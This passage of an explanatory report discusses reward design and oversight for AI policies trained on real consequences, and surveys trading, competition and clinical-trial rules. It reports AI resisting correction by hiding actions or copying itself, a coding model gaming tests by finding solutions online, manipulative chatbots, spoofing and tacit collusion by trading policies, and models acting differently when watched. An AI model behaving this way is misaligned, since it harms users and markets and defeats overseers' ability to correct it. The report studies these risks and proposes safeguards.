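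He agrees that correcting mistakes works now. Developers train a system, see what it does, switch it off if they don't like the result, and try again. He expects this to keep working for quite a while and to produce impressive, profitable systems. But he argues that this approach fails once an AI can plan well enough to treat correction as an obstacle. An AI that expects its developers to change its goal could hide what it is doing or copy itself elsewhere. By the time a bad reward had visible effects, it might be too late to change the reward.

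Readers of the post raised several replies:

- One suggested that Silver might say researchers will have time to fix the problem before any AI can do irreversible damage. Byrnes answered that nobody knows whether the problem has a solution.
- Another argued that an AI that games its rewards would also be bad at useful work, so developers would have to solve gaming in order to make progress. Byrnes replied that they could simply withhold the reward until they had seen the work succeed, which would make the AI more capable without changing what it was trying to do.
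- A third thought that an AI would form its values while it was still too weak to coerce anyone. Byrnes compared this to expecting a chess program that had learned not to lose its queen never to discover a queen sacrifice.

Byrnes himself limits the objection to agents that learn nearly all their behaviour from rewards. Today's language models get most of theirs from imitating human writing, so he accepts that a model's apparent kindness is some evidence that it really is kind. But he thinks imitation offers less protection as developers add more reinforcement learning, and training on real-world consequences would add a lot of it.

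User correction can also fail well before an AI can foresee a correction and prevent it. The chatbot that manipulated only the most susceptible 2 percent of its simulated users received good ratings from them. In the two-level plan, those ratings would have indicated to the upper level that nothing was wrong.

### Verifiers that improve with the model

*The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed reward can stay effective as a model becomes more capable, so developers have to keep improving the verifier along with the model. A good verifier has to be practical to use at scale, reflect what the user wants, and be hard to fool. The Qwen Team finds that existing verifiers usually meet only two of these requirements. Software tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to fool, but they check only part of what the user wants. Language-model judges are also easy to run at scale and check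 more, but a stronger model learns to fool them. Human experts are good at judging what the user wants and are hard to fool, but they can't review enough work.

The team tried its approach on software repairs. Its model sometimes passed the tests by finding the original programmer's solution online. During training, a monitor examined the commands the model ran, the files it opened and the websites it visited, and penalised suspicious patterns. At regular intervals, an AI reviewer looked for new tricks and added them to the monitor's list of patterns to penalise.

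| Average over three benchmarks | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Total passed | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at the total would have chosen the model that cheated more. The 0.6 percent may be too low, because it includes only shortcuts the monitor recognised, and training had penalised the model for those. As with Byrd's spoofing detector, a new trick would have counted as honest work. But the increase in apparently honest passes is large and hard to explain unless the model also got better at repairing software.

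Another of the team's experiments supports grounded rewards. A model trained with judges that looked at a web page's code or at screenshots wrote longer and longer code. When the verifier instead clicked through the working page and scored what happened, code length stayed stable and the pages scored better on problems outside the training set.

### Borrowing from courts

Some work on reward design now goes beyond better verifiers and compares the task to designing institutions, such as courts. A court also must decide without knowing the truth for certain, while the people in front of it have reasons to mislead it. To handle this, courts use appeals, separate levels of judges, rules of evidence and records of earlier cases, and training could use similar arrangements.

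With an appeal, a system could report that a task is impossible or that a verifier is broken, so cheating would not be the only way to earn a reward. DeepMind's cooling policy, for example, learned to work around a thermometer whose readings differed from another's. The policy had no way to report the discrepancy and no reward for doing so.

To discourage false appeals, the system could state the probability p that a judge will uphold its appeal, and receive a penalty of (p − o)², where o is 1 if the judge upholds it and 0 otherwise. If the real chance is 30 percent, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 30 percent and 0.57 for stating 90 percent, so the system has a reason not to exaggerate. Random audits would catch some of the cases where the system should have appealed but didn't, and a record of past tricks would help verifiers recognise new versions of them.

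No one has yet shown that a whole system of this kind works, and its parts could all miss the same problems. The penalty also rewards predicting the judge's decision, which may be wrong. Judges that need more resources could review those that need fewer, with people making the final decision, but a policy can generate new cases far faster than people can decide them.

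## What supervision would training on real markets and equipment need?

A company that trains a trading policy in live markets has to follow rules on automated trading, whatever reward it uses. But regulators wrote those rules for finished programs, so they are hard to apply to a policy that is still learning. A company that lets a model learn by running a shop has to obey ordinary consumer and business law, which contains almost nothing about training.

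### Rules for automated trading

Most traders reach a US stock exchange through a broker. Under the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the SEC adopted in 2010, the broker has to check each order before it reaches the exchange. The broker's system must reject orders that would exceed a customer's preset credit limit or whose price or size suggests a mistake. The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in August 2012 when its faulty software sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes.

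These checks work well for a policy that is exploring, because it will send unusual orders. They are much less effective against a policy that has learned to manipulate prices. Each order in a spoofing cycle can have a normal size and price, because it is the sequence of orders that deceives other traders.

The European Union's rules cover more of the process. Its main law on financial markets, MiFID II, is supplemented by a regulation on automated trading called RTS 6, and the UK kept a version of both after leaving the EU. A firm must test a trading program before using it and again before any "substantial update", and must do much of this testing away from the live market. The firm then sets limits on the program's orders and positions. While the program runs, the firm must monitor it in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem, and must have a kill switch that cancels all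 its open orders at once.

Continuous training makes the term "substantial update" hard to apply. Suppose a policy updates every night, and each update changes a random 1 percent of its decisions. No single update looks substantial, but after 250 trading days only about 8 percent of the decisions (0.99²⁵⁰) would be unchanged. The firm would have to repeat its tests every night if it treated every update as substantial, but if it treated none as substantial, it would soon be running a policy that nobody had tested.

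Exchanges also search their order records for manipulation, and RTS 6 requires firms to do the same with their own trading. The firm's system must be able to produce alerts by the start of the next trading day, but a policy that trains overnight would already have learned from any profit the manipulation made. The firm could easily fix this by holding back each update until someone had cleared the alerts, though RTS 6 doesn't require it.

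This table gives a rough idea of what each control would do about a policy in training:

| What the policy does | US broker's checks | European firm's own controls | Exchange surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends an order 100 times too large | Block it | Block it | The order never arrives |
| Spoofs with orders of normal size | No effect | Should raise an alert by the next day | May detect it, often much later |
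| Buys shares to raise the payout of a private contract | No effect | May raise an alert if they cover both positions | Covers only the shares |
| Sells crash insurance within its limits | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Holds back in step with rival policies | No effect | Probably no effect | Probably no effect |

*Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reports that agencies now use AI to monitor exposures and communication. Monitoring exposures might reveal a hidden risk, but monitoring communication won't help with policies that collude through prices alone, since they leave no messages to read.

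US rules also require chemical plants that hold large amounts of hazardous substances to analyse what could go wrong and to review most changes to equipment or procedures before making them. These rules raise the same question about whether a nightly update counts as a change. Such rules rarely cover an office cooling plant, and DeepMind's researchers and the building staff had to write their own limits.

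### Manipulation without a manipulator

US futures law defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the order trades. At Michael Coscia's trial, the programmer could testify about what Coscia had asked for. Similar evidence of intent may not exist for a learning policy if its developer asked only for profit.

In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Davis Polk lawyer Joseph Hall asks whether anything can substitute for scienter, the legal term for a guilty state of mind, when no person is behind a financial crime. He raises the question after an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company without human instruction.

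Existing law fills part of the gap. The EU's market abuse rules prohibit orders that are likely to give a misleading signal about supply or demand, whatever the trader intended, although criminal penalties generally require intent. US regulators can act against a firm for failing to supervise its trading, and negligence is enough for some civil fraud charges. Once a surveillance alert has flagged the pattern, a developer that keeps training on the profits will also struggle to claim it didn't know. But this gives firms a reason not to look too closely at what their policies are doing.

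Mizuta, whose genetic algorithm discovered manipulation in a simulated market, concluded that regulators may need to make AI developers responsible for preventing such manipulation. Regulators would then not have to establish intent. The duty would also affect how developers train AI, because the simplest way to comply is to stop rewarding manipulation.

### Collusion without an agreement

Competition law has a similar gap. Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues (2021), in *Winning at Any Cost*, explain that EU law prohibits agreements between companies, decisions by their associations, and "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly replace competition with practical cooperation. A company may still watch its rivals' prices and adapt to them intelligently. High prices alone are not an offence, because the law doesn't hold companies responsible for a market outcome. In transparent markets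 with few sellers, such as petrol stations, it can be impossible to tell from the prices whether companies cooperated or only adapted to each other. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act similarly requires a contract, combination or conspiracy.

Schlechtinger and colleagues hoped that a record of the programs' actions would show where adaptation turns into cooperation. They trained three learners to play rock paper scissors and reported a collusive stage after about 40 episodes of 300 games each. This is weak evidence, because the three rewards in every game add up to zero, so the learners had nothing to gain as a group. Random play would also have given each an average of zero. Two learners did beat the third for a while, but only after the researchers let one send its move to the other or rewarded both for the third's losses.

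Recent American measures mostly deal with a different arrangement, in which competitors share a program. In 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, alleging that its software used landlords' private lease data to recommend rents to their competitors. Under a settlement announced in November 2025, RealPage may not use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent, and may train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old. RealPage also accepted a court-appointed monitor, but it paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing.

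The 12-month rule is unusual because it restricts what a pricing model may learn from. But it would not have affected Calvano and colleagues' programs, which learned to punish price cuts using only the two sellers' latest prices and their own profits.

California's law, in force since January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning one that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data. It bans using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and it bans coercing others into adopting the algorithm's prices. It also makes cases easier to bring, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only residential rents but goes further. A landlord can break it by knowingly or recklessly setting rents on the advice of software that pools several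 landlords' data, even if the landlords have never been in contact.

Laws like these could help if neighbouring petrol stations bought their software from one supplier that pooled their data. They don't cover two firms whose separate programs each learn from posted prices not to undercut the other. The US Federal Trade Commission can challenge unfair methods of competition without proving an agreement, but when it tried this against makers of a petrol additive whose prices had moved in parallel, an appeals court ruled against it in 1984. For now, most tacit collusion between independently trained programs is probably legal in both the US and the EU.

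### The Bank of England's warnings

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, argued in *Agents of change* (2026), a June speech to central bankers, that AI's capabilities were accelerating and that regulators should expect more surprises. According to Reuters (Seers, 2026), she said that existing frameworks had not been designed for autonomous agents, and that relying on a human to oversee every action was "unlikely to be realistic".

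The arithmetic supports her view. A policy that sends one order a second would send 23,400 in a six-and-a-half-hour US trading day, and a person who spent ten seconds on each would need 65 hours to review them. In February, Jakubowski (2026) reported in *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* that firms had already told the Bank the approach was under strain.

Breeden mainly worried that many agents would respond to the same event in the same way and turn a fall in prices into a crash. The Bank is considering circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market. The Next Web's *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026) notes that she didn't propose specific rules. US exchanges already pause all trading if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day. Such measures make sense against a crash, but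 they would do nothing about a policy that spoofs in a calm market or overcharges for years.

She also compared AI models to teenagers, who lie about what they have done and behave differently when somebody is watching. A human must therefore answer for the model, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤*. If models do behave differently when watched, tests before deployment will miss some misconduct, as emissions tests missed Volkswagen's.

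Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, warned in 2024 that neural networks could learn to amplify a shock because doing so was profitable (Milliken, 2024, *Bank of England policymaker sees risk AI traders may stoke shocks*). His remedies, as summarised by the law firm Ashurst, include testing trading algorithms alongside other agents in a sandbox, limiting their risks and losses, and watching for erratic behaviour. He returned to the subject in *Principals and Agents*, a Bank of England speech of 11 November 2026. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports his warning that autonomous agents could collude, make markets more volatile and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers.

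Traders are less worried. St. Clair (2026) reports in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* that they expect the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to protect their jobs for some time. They have an interest in believing this, but adoption figures support them. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 80 percent of firms that answered in full used agents to support decisions that people controlled, and only 2 percent had agents with broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

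Those figures may understate the need for supervision, since a policy can learn from live profits without replacing a trader. One that only chooses when to send a human's orders could still learn to push the closing price. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) calls for robust access controls and monitoring, and for rigorous testing, including by outside specialists such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Firms don't yet have to follow the committee's judgements. The Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements are also studying AI portfolio managers in simulated markets, in a project called Logos.

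### How clinical trials handle the problem

Drug trials expose people to a treatment to learn whether it works, much as a learning policy exposes customers to actions with uncertain effects. Large trials usually have an independent data monitoring committee of doctors and statisticians. The researchers don't know which patients are receiving the drug, but the committee can compare the groups at set times and recommend stopping the trial. Sponsors usually follow its advice, and ethics boards and regulators can halt a trial themselves.

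The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows how a reward based on accurate measurements could still favour a harmful treatment. Doctors were giving heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, on the reasonable theory that such beats led to sudden death. Every patient in the main comparison had first shown fewer irregular beats on a drug. In 1989 the organisers stopped giving two of the drugs after the monitoring board saw the deaths. By the final count, 63 of the 755 patients on those drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. A reward based on heart rhythm would have favoured both drugs.

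The board could see this because it tracked deaths, the outcome that mattered, and had a comparison group. A developer can sometimes create a comparison group, as DeepMind did in its cooling trial by running the old controller on alternate days. This is harder in markets because a policy's trades also change prices for everyone in the comparison group.

Frequent checking causes false alarms. If a committee looks at accumulating results five times and applies the usual 5 percent threshold each time, it has about a 14 percent chance of seeing a difference that isn't there. Trials therefore use stricter thresholds for early looks, and a monitor that checked a policy every day would need to do the same.

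A drug also stays the same during a trial, and patients agree to take part. A policy in training can change, so evidence from March may describe one that no longer exists in June. The EU's AI Act comes closest to copying the clinical trial model, because it requires an approved plan, and usually informed consent, before a developer tests certain high-risk systems on people in real conditions. Its high-risk list includes hiring and credit scoring, but not trading or retail pricing.

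### Requirements for consequential-feedback training

A workable set of rules would need at least the following:

1. The developer starts with small sums or a single machine and raises the limits only after checking the results. Loss limits alone are not enough, because a fund that sells options, as LJM's did, can lose most of its money before it has time to close its positions. Position limits are stronger. In the closing-price example, the most a trader can make is λN²/4, so cutting the contract from 10,000 shares to 1,000 cuts the maximum profit from $25,000 to $250. For the same reason, good conduct at a small scale proves little about a larger one, and the checks have to be repeated at each stage. RTS 6 requires limits on trading programs but doesn't require firms to raise them in stages. Pricing software and AI-run shops have no equivalent.

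2. The developer keeps complete logs, including cancelled orders, messages, each reward and each version of the policy. Economists studying German petrol stations had to guess which ones used pricing software, while Andon Labs could identify lies to suppliers because it had the text each model saw. Financial firms already have to record their orders and material changes to their trading software. None of the rules described here requires a record of the rewards, which would show whether training had reinforced a manipulative trade.

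3. An outside monitor can halt the training as well as the trading. A kill switch cancels a policy's orders but leaves what it has learned, so the monitor also needs the power to restore an earlier version. In Bottleneck Labs' experiment, the company stopped the agents only after strangers had complained about invoices. A payment company might have acted sooner, and Denton (2025), in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, proposes using financial infrastructure as a reversible checkpoint for this purpose. The monitor has to check many conversations, because a policy may mistreat only a few people, as the feedback-trained chatbot did. RealPage has a monitor because the government sued it. No general rule requires one in advance.

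4. The developer tells the people affected. The office workers in the invented energy example could have objected to 29-degree rooms, and the job seekers whom Grok emailed could have opted out. European trading firms must tell regulators and exchanges that they use algorithms, EU law generally requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, and New York requires a notice when a business uses personal data to set a price by algorithm. None of these tells people that a system is learning from how they react. Notice has a cost, since the journalists who knew that an AI ran their newsroom shop talked it into giving away its stock. In an anonymous market, the exchange would have to receive the notice on other traders' behalf.

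5. A named company or person is liable for the harm, with enough money or insurance to pay for it. In Byrd's simulation, the spoofer's profit was under one percent of the order-book traders' losses, so surrendering it would not come close to compensating them. The businesses in Andon Labs' real-money contest had $1,000 each, which wouldn't cover one serious claim. California has barred companies from arguing in their defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously, and brokers have to answer for their market-access controls. But the Bank's committee still regards liability and compensation for agents' transactions as unresolved, and no general rule requires a developer to name the responsible party, or show that it can pay, before training begins.
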